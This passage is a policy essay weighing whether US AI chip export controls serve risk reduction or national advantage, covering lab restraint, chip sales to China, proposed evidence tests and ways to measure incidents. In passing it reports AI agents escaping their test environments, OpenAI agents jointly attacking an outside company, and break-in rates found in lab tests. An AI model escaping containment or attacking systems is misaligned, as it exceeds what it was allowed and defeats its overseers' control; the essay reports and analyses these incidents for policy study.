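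Another objection is that the United States might slow down just as its export controls failed. In the least favorable of Rhodium Group's scenarios, the compute gap is only 3x in 2030. If the gap between individual labs shrank in the same proportion from Parrack's figures, an American lab would have about 1.2 times its rival's compute and do research 8 percent faster. Almost any cap on research would then put it behind. On this argument, denying rivals compute lets American labs slow down without losing their lead, so a government that wants its labs to be careful has a strong reason to enforce chip controls. The argument gives little support for enforcing the controls while requiring nothing of the labs.

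The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident and never regain it. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, contrasting AI with the nuclear arms race. A country that fell behind in missiles could build more, but if better AI builds better AI, a country that falls behind will also improve more slowly and may never catch up.

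Brose's argument should be taken seriously because nobody has seen a full cycle of recursive self-improvement. But the speed of self-improvement also depends on compute, so a country with several times as many chips could close a small gap if it noticed in time, though a large one might be permanent. This is a reason to slow down in steps, with frequent checks on Chinese progress, rather than begin a long pause that would be hard to reverse.

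Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States would have an advantage because its compute would let it run about nine times as many AI workers. Lennart Heim had made the same argument at RAND. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 ÷ 0.5). The ratio would be lower if several American labs each matched China's research compute. The extra workers would help in an economic or military contest and in defending computer networks, but they would help less against catastrophic misuse.

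### The federal record since 2023

The United States has had a lead throughout this period, and its government has regulated American labs less as their models have become more dangerous.

In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies to test their models before release. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports from any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer had to notify the Commerce Department of the training, describe how it protected the model's weights and share the results of its safety tests. The order did not let officials block a model that failed those tests.

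President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, ending the duty after less than 15 months. This is a counterexample to Krishnan's view that rules only grow.

The next dispute was over state laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California and New York went ahead with their disclosure laws anyway.

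In 2026, the White House acted through executive orders and agreements with companies. These included a September order on "super intelligence" and an accompanying accord that created no legal duties.

The government's two-week suspension of Anthropic's Fable model in June is the main exception. It shows that officials will hold up an American release when they consider the danger serious enough. But the suspension applied only to that model, and officials did not create a requirement for later ones.

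### Models that companies held back

Companies have shown more restraint than the government has required of them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing and refining it before releasing it in March 2023. Some of that work made the model more useful as well as safer, so not all of the delay counts as restraint. Two weeks after the release, an open letter called on every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no frontier lab did so.

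The clearest case of restraint is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld it from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability and gave it only to selected organizations that could use it to repair their own software. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Those organizations had about two months with this kind of model before the public did.

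Anthropic gave up some revenue by waiting, and it could do so because no rival was selling a comparable model. This is close to how a lead is supposed to work. But the company delayed only the model's release, not the development of AI, so it lost very little of its lead. It could still use Mythos in its own research and train a successor, and Chinese labs couldn't distill a model they couldn't access.

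Labs held back development later, and only briefly. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after its agents had repeatedly escaped from their test environments. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In Amodei's original example, American labs would spend six months of a two-year lead on safety, but no lab is known to have stopped development for anywhere near that long.

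The labs' motives may also be mixed. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that their calls for pacing may be sincere, but argues that a slowdown would also suit them strategically by giving them time to deal with problems created by their models' rapid advance. A pause can reduce risk whatever the reason for it, but a lab that slows down because it suits the business will probably speed up again when that changes.

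### Whether the lead was too short

Labs may have used little of their lead because it was so short. The Hoover Institution's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang, puts the lead at six to nine months. Wang argues that Americans need to settle their fears about AI in order to pull further ahead.

A lab with a short lead might also be saving it for later. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan in case governments fail to agree on a global pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would keep going until they were on the brink of superintelligence, then stop together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, using very advanced models to help. Alexander opposes asking these companies to stop alone today, because they would lose the lead they would need then.

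Until the time comes to stop, a lab that follows this plan looks the same as one that never intends to. The plan also depends on executives keeping their word when they stand to gain the most from continuing.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, prefers an earlier test, in which one lab would pause, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if the others didn't follow. He thinks it may be no easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which companies seldom do.

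If the lead has been too short, a longer one should produce more restraint, but there are two reasons to doubt that it would produce much. First, the lead that matters most to OpenAI is its lead over Anthropic and Google, which export controls don't lengthen. Second, a short lead can explain why labs don't pause for a year, but it doesn't explain why no federal law requires them to test their models. A rule that delays labs by eight days would use up only a small part of a seven-month lead.

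### Whether the danger was not yet evident

The timing of restraint fits the evidence of danger better than it fits the length of the lead. Since 2023 the lead has been as long as 14 months, but most of the examples of restraint come from 2026, when it was about half that. In 2026 models became able to break into real companies' systems. Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI paused its training, and Amodei went from asking for transparency to asking for a speed limit.

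The labs have responded unevenly to evidence, though. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model seven weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The White House responded to that summer's incidents with an unenforceable accord.

If labs and officials act only when they see a danger, a longer lead won't change their behavior by itself. It would help after a serious warning, by giving them more time before a Chinese lab had a model with the same abilities. A lead of a few months may be too short for Congress to hold hearings, let alone pass a law.

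### Whether the political will was absent

Pacing needs the government's help even if every lab wants it. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Carnegie Endowment researchers Leicht and Singer describe two steps. The companies would first have to agree on a suitable pace and on how to check that each was keeping to it. The government would then have to remove legal barriers to coordination and bind any company that refused to join. Leicht judged in September that Trump wasn't interested and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. He also noted that some say the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating at all.

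The strongest support for this explanation is that the Trump administration ended a reporting duty that cost developers almost nothing, while American labs were ahead, and has not replaced it. A short lead doesn't explain that very well, because reporting takes little time. Nor does a lack of evidence, because reporting is one of the ways officials would get it.

If officials lack the political will to adopt safety rules, a longer lead over China would only give the US a larger advantage. Officials would have one less reason to refuse the rules, but no new reason to adopt them. A change in public pressure might do more. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities in every party said it was too fast, though they may not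 be willing to accept a smaller lead over China.

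## What evidence would tell the two readings apart

Export controls alone can't show which reading of the policy is right, because an official would keep advanced chips from a careless rival whether the aim was to prevent a catastrophe or only to help American companies win. Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one reading than the other, so the best places to look are decisions in which safety and advantage conflict, such as whether to allow a sale that would earn money but equip a lab with poor safeguards.

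### Five tests

| Test | Risk-reduction reading predicts | Advantage reading predicts | Finding in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do officials approve chip sales for revenue? | No. They refuse, or make the buyer meet safety terms. | Yes if the aim is commercial, no if it is national supremacy. | Mostly yes. The government takes 25 percent and sets no terms on model safety, but still bars the best chips. |
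| Do domestic duties grow as the lead grows? | Yes | No | Not yet tested, because the lead has not clearly grown. |
| Does a stated lead or danger sign trigger restraint? | Yes, and officials name it in advance. | No | No stated trigger. Officials suspended one model in June 2026. |
| Do officials treat reckless domestic developers like foreign ones? | Yes, as far as the law allows. | No | No |
| Would officials trade some lead for verified mutual limits? | Yes, if they could check compliance. | No | No known offer. Talks have covered alerts and military decisions. |

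The tests on duties and triggers apply mainly to the argument from a lead. Someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from China doesn't expect domestic rules to grow, so a lack of such rules isn't evidence against that view. But they should still expect officials to refuse risky chip sales and to react when an American lab turns out to be reckless.

### Chip sales and revenue

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, testified under oath on December 1 about how the government came to take a share of H200 sales. The interview was published in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), and Hugh Cameron reports Huang's account in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026). According to Huang, President Trump first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds, Huang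 suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25. Huang added that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same fee on Blackwell chips.

The government had already made a similar deal over the H20, a weaker chip. It barred sales to China in 2025, then allowed them after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips". Taking a share of the revenue doesn't make a chip safer in the buyer's hands, so these deals are hard to explain as risk reduction.

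Revenue probably wasn't Washington's main reason for licensing the sales. The government's 25 percent share of the $2.4 billion in licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in its latest reported quarter would be about $600 million, a trivial part of federal income. Nvidia had much more at stake, since Huang estimated the Chinese market it had left at about $100 billion a year.

But some evidence suggests the government was not selling to anyone who paid. It approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to ship, and it did not allow sales of Blackwells. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the Commerce Department defends its rule by saying it imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants.

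The list of buyers makes that defense less convincing. The department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, and they account for 31 percent of the approvals. A government worried about misuse would presumably refuse these buyers first. Three unnamed people told reporters that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

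A hawk seeking supremacy would refuse to sell, so a refusal would not prove that officials wanted to reduce catastrophic risk. November's restrictions on remote access are therefore evidence against a purely commercial policy, but not against one that seeks national advantage. A license that depended on how the buyer tests and secures its models would be much stronger evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because neither a chip seller nor a hawk has much reason to require that.

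### Duties and restraint at home

In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them. Claire Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated this as a major change, and it was one for an administration that had abolished its predecessor's reporting rule. But companies can decline, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives officials no authority to block a launch. The White House finalized a testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't tell how demanding it is.

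Congress may produce better evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, though their draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress passed the power to block models, it would be restricting domestic labs in a way that the advantage reading does not predict. But a law passed in 2027 would not show that a longer lead had produced it. Rhodium Group describes a Democratic sweep of the November midterm elections amid a backlash against the technology industry, and new legislators might regulate AI whatever the lead was.

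The administration has not said how long a lead American labs would need before they could slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that the labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the lead is itself the defense, any slowdown that shortens it weakens the defense, however long the lead is.

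David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, leaves restraint to the companies. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that labs can slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline them. He also thinks the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to set a trigger for restraint.

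The government treats reckless developers differently depending on where they are based. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company in July, and OpenAI faced no new federal duty as a result. The chip rules also treat careful and careless labs in China the same way.

Part of the difference is legal, because no federal statute lets officials stop an American lab from training a model. They could ask Congress for that power, but Trump wrote in September that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", and Department of Justice prosecutors usually act only after a crime. The June suspension of Anthropic's Fable, however, is an exception to the lenient treatment of American labs.

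### Offers of mutual limits

Trump's public statements are evidence against a trade. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Two days earlier, he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But in the same week, his Treasury secretary proposed the channel for AI incidents. Officials may therefore be willing to accept more in private than the public refusals suggest.

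The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work.

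These agreements could prevent a terrible accident, but they don't help tell the two readings apart, because they don't weaken either country's position in AI. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, so a government seeking only advantage could sign it.

An offer to ease chip controls would be a better test. Roytburg reports that looser controls were among President Xi's top requests in September, and the leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If the United States gives up some control over chips in return for farm purchases or tariff cuts, that will support the advantage reading. If it instead asks for inspections of large training runs and accepts the same inspections at home, that will strongly support the risk-reduction reading. A Chinese refusal would not weaken that evidence, though the public might never learn of the offer.

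### Opposing safety rules but supporting chip sales

Some people oppose domestic safety rules because the rules might make the United States lose its lead, yet support selling China advanced chips. Scott Alexander argues in an Astral Codex Ten post that this combination can't come from a sober analysis of the race, since chip sales shrink the lead far more than safety testing does.

The approved H200s give a rough comparison. The Commerce Department cleared nearly 580,000 of them, and an H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100. China had the equivalent of about 1.86 million H100s at the end of 2025, so delivering all the approved chips would have raised its compute by about 31 percent. With the supply of chips growing 2.5-fold a year, that is worth:

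12 × ln(1.31) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 3.5 months

By the same formula, testing and disclosure would shorten American labs' lead by about eight days. The chip sales would therefore shorten it by roughly 14 times as much. The formula overstates how much compute affects the lead, but it does so for both figures. The actual loss from the chip sales has been smaller because few of the chips have reached the mainland.

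Alexander considers three defenses of chip sales:

- **Sales keep China dependent on American chips.** Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia have less reason to build up Huawei. Alexander replies that Beijing wants to make its own chips in any case and will use American ones while it learns how.
- **Scarcity makes Chinese labs more efficient.** Alexander doubts that it has, and notes that American researchers already look for efficiencies as hard as they can. If scarcity really helped, he adds, strict safety rules that left American labs with fewer chips should help them too.
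- **A very large lead would frighten China into catching up faster.** Alexander finds this too clever, but his main reply is that someone who wants a modest lead can't reject safety rules for making the lead smaller.

The fear of alarming Beijing is a serious safety argument, because a government that expects to lose the race might attack. But Alexander is right that this argument also removes the usual objection to domestic rules.

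The best defense of selling chips to China while opposing safety rules is that the sales might give the United States leverage that the rules would not. According to Rhodium Group, opponents of tighter controls are betting that China's reliance on American compute will become strategic leverage. On this view, the United States gives up part of its lead now so that it can cut China off later. If that leverage is valuable enough, it is consistent to accept this loss while rejecting safety rules that would reduce the lead by less but bring no leverage.

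Selling chips to China looks unlikely to make it dependent on American suppliers, because it is ordering few of them. Bessent attributes the "paucity" of Chinese H200 orders to Beijing's effort to build its own chip industry. Renting chips to Chinese labs is more likely to give the United States leverage, because an American cloud company can monitor how a customer uses them and cut off access. That works only if the labs can't get the same computing power from smugglers or unregulated data centers, and Rhodium thinks any coherent policy has to close those routes first. Even then, officials would have to use the leverage to obtain safety commitments, which they have not done so far.

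The two positions are also consistent for anyone who doubts the danger altogether. According to Rhodium, the camp around Huang treats recursive self-improvement as an ordinary step in AI development. If catastrophe is very unlikely and no early lead will be decisive, safety rules are a waste of money and chip sales are good business. But supporters of this view concede the advantage reading, since they no longer claim to be preventing a catastrophe.

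The government may also look inconsistent because its officials disagree. The Commerce Department licensed the H200s, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule against remote access. Each could have a coherent policy even if the policies are inconsistent with one another.

### Commercial motives

Anthropic supports both chip controls and domestic regulation, so it avoids the inconsistency above. Its critics reply that both policies help its business, because chip controls hold back Chinese competitors and safety rules impose costs on American ones. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) adds that large American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding their commercial edge.

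Karpf grants that Dario Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that every part of his pacing plan helps Anthropic. Anthropic wants the government to require tests and audits that the company already carries out, so its rivals would bear most of the new cost. Karpf also observes that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Roytburg similarly argues that the extensive testing and verification that Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend would be easiest for rich companies and probably hardest for open-weight developers.

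Anthropic's position on open-weight models fits this pattern. Mike Masnick noted on Techdirt in July that Nvidia had organized an open letter against restricting such models. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence drew attention, leaving Anthropic as the only major holdout. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so restrictions on them would not directly harm it.

The companies and investors on the other side have financial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more developers can run open models, and it wants the Chinese market back. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by an advocacy group, describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments whose policies have benefited the industry. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that investors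 and founders gathered in San Francisco were delighted when Trump told companies to police themselves. Dismissing every argument made by someone with a financial interest would leave very few arguments about chips or regulation to consider.

A company's motives, like an official's, don't determine what a policy does. Licensed evaluators who catch a dangerous model before it escapes reduce risk, even if Anthropic wanted them partly to burden its competitors. Similarly, Nvidia's interest in selling chips to China doesn't show that the argument from dependence is wrong.

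Knowing who profits helps readers decide what to check. A lab might support rules that sound strict but burden it little, as with the unlicensed evaluators in Anthropic's leaked bill. Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity than essays. Anthropic has turned away Chinese-owned customers and delayed training its next model, and both are some evidence of sincerity. But turning away those customers also benefits Anthropic commercially, because it denies rivals a model to copy.

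### How far one observation should move a reader

Bayes' rule shows how much a single observation should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, with a 50 percent chance that each reading is correct. Officials then approve H200 sales for a share of the proceeds and set no terms on model safety. The reader thinks this had a 0.6 chance of happening on the advantage reading and a 0.2 chance on the risk-reduction reading. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same for any others:

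Chance of the advantage reading = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75%

The odds should shift only by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two readings. The observation is three times as likely under the alternative reading as under the risk-reduction reading, so even odds become 3:1 for the alternative. A reader who had given the alternative a 20 percent chance would now give it 43 percent, and would still think the risk-reduction reading more likely.

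Suppose the reader then learns that officials suspended Fable over a cybersecurity danger, and gives this a 0.2 chance on the advantage reading and 0.6 on the other. The ratio is 1 to 3, so the odds return from 3:1 to 1:1 and the chance of the advantage reading falls back to 50 percent. Export controls might have a 0.9 chance on both readings, a ratio of 1, so learning about them would leave the odds unchanged.

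Much of the disagreement is about these probabilities. Someone persuaded by the argument from dependence might put the probability of the H200 sales at 0.5 under the risk-reduction reading, instead of 0.2. The sales would then raise the probability of the advantage reading only from 50 to 55 percent.

Readers also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the H20 deal and the H200 deal each tripled the odds of the advantage reading, together they would take a reader from 50 to 90 percent. But the first deal made the second likely on either reading. If the second deal then had a probability of 0.9 on the advantage reading and 0.6 on the other, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the reader ends at 82 percent. A general dislike of regulation could also explain the lack of duties, the lack of a trigger and the lenient treatment of American labs, so these count for much less than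 three independent pieces of evidence would.

### Measuring the effect on the lead

The tests above mostly show how officials behave, but the danger depends on what happens at the labs. If controls lengthen the lead and labs use the extra time on safety, the policy is working as it should under the risk-reduction reading. If the lead grows but safety work doesn't, the advantage reading looks more plausible, unless delaying Chinese labs has removed enough danger on its own. If the lead doesn't grow at all, the controls have failed even to gain an advantage.

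Researchers could use the November rule on remote access for a before-and-after comparison, recording how far each new Chinese model trails the American frontier for a year before the rule and for 18 months after it. They should measure dangerous abilities separately from general ones. A useful baseline is the estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), that in July leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

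A simple comparison would mix the rule's effect with the effects of other changes. American labs are also cracking down on distillation, Beijing limits chip imports, and faster AI-driven research could lengthen the lead even without export controls. Some labs may rush to train models before the rule's grace period for existing operators ends in mid-February 2027.

Comparing Chinese labs with one another would remove some of these effects. Suppose labs that rented most of their compute abroad go from 7 months behind to 11, while those that trained on chips in China go from 7 to 9. A crackdown on distillation should slow both groups, so the renters' extra two months are a better estimate of the rule's effect. The estimate would still be uncertain, because the Chinese lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023 and a few releases could produce a two-month difference by chance. Renters might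 also switch to smuggled chips or keep their best models private.

### Measuring restraint and incidents

Researchers could test whether labs use the lead for safety by dividing the time a lab gives up by the lead available. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is about 20 percent of a seven-month lead. Amodei's 2025 example set aside 6 months of 24, or 25 percent. Anthropic has come close to that proportion, although six weeks allows much less safety research than six months, and the rest of the industry has not matched Anthropic.

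The trend in the share of the lead used for delay matters more than its current level. If the lead grows to 10 months and the delay stays at six weeks, the share falls to 14 percent, which would suggest that labs are keeping the extra lead instead of using it for safety. Spending on safety, particularly its share of research compute, would be a useful second measure, but labs would have to publish audited figures.

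Safety work would also need a common definition, because a lab can describe ordinary product testing that way. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would again. Others can check a claim like that only if the company gives dates and says what it would otherwise have trained. A rise in safety work might also be a response to a frightening incident rather than to the lead over China, and a lab whose closest rival is American may not respond to that lead at all.

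Incident rates by country would show where control is failing, but no comparable figures exist. Anthropic found about one break-in per 23,500 runs in its own tests. A Chinese lab with the same rate that checked 20,000 runs would have a 43 percent chance of finding none. It would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower. These calculations assume that runs are independent, which was untrue when about 700 OpenAI agents joined in one attack.

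Countries would also have to search equally hard for incidents and count the same things, or the country that reported most honestly would look the most dangerous. Outside evaluators could avoid part of this problem by running identical tests on models from both countries, but those tests wouldn't show how carefully each lab supervises its own agents during training. A low rate of small incidents is also only limited evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, because a more capable model might misbehave less often but do far more damage when it does.
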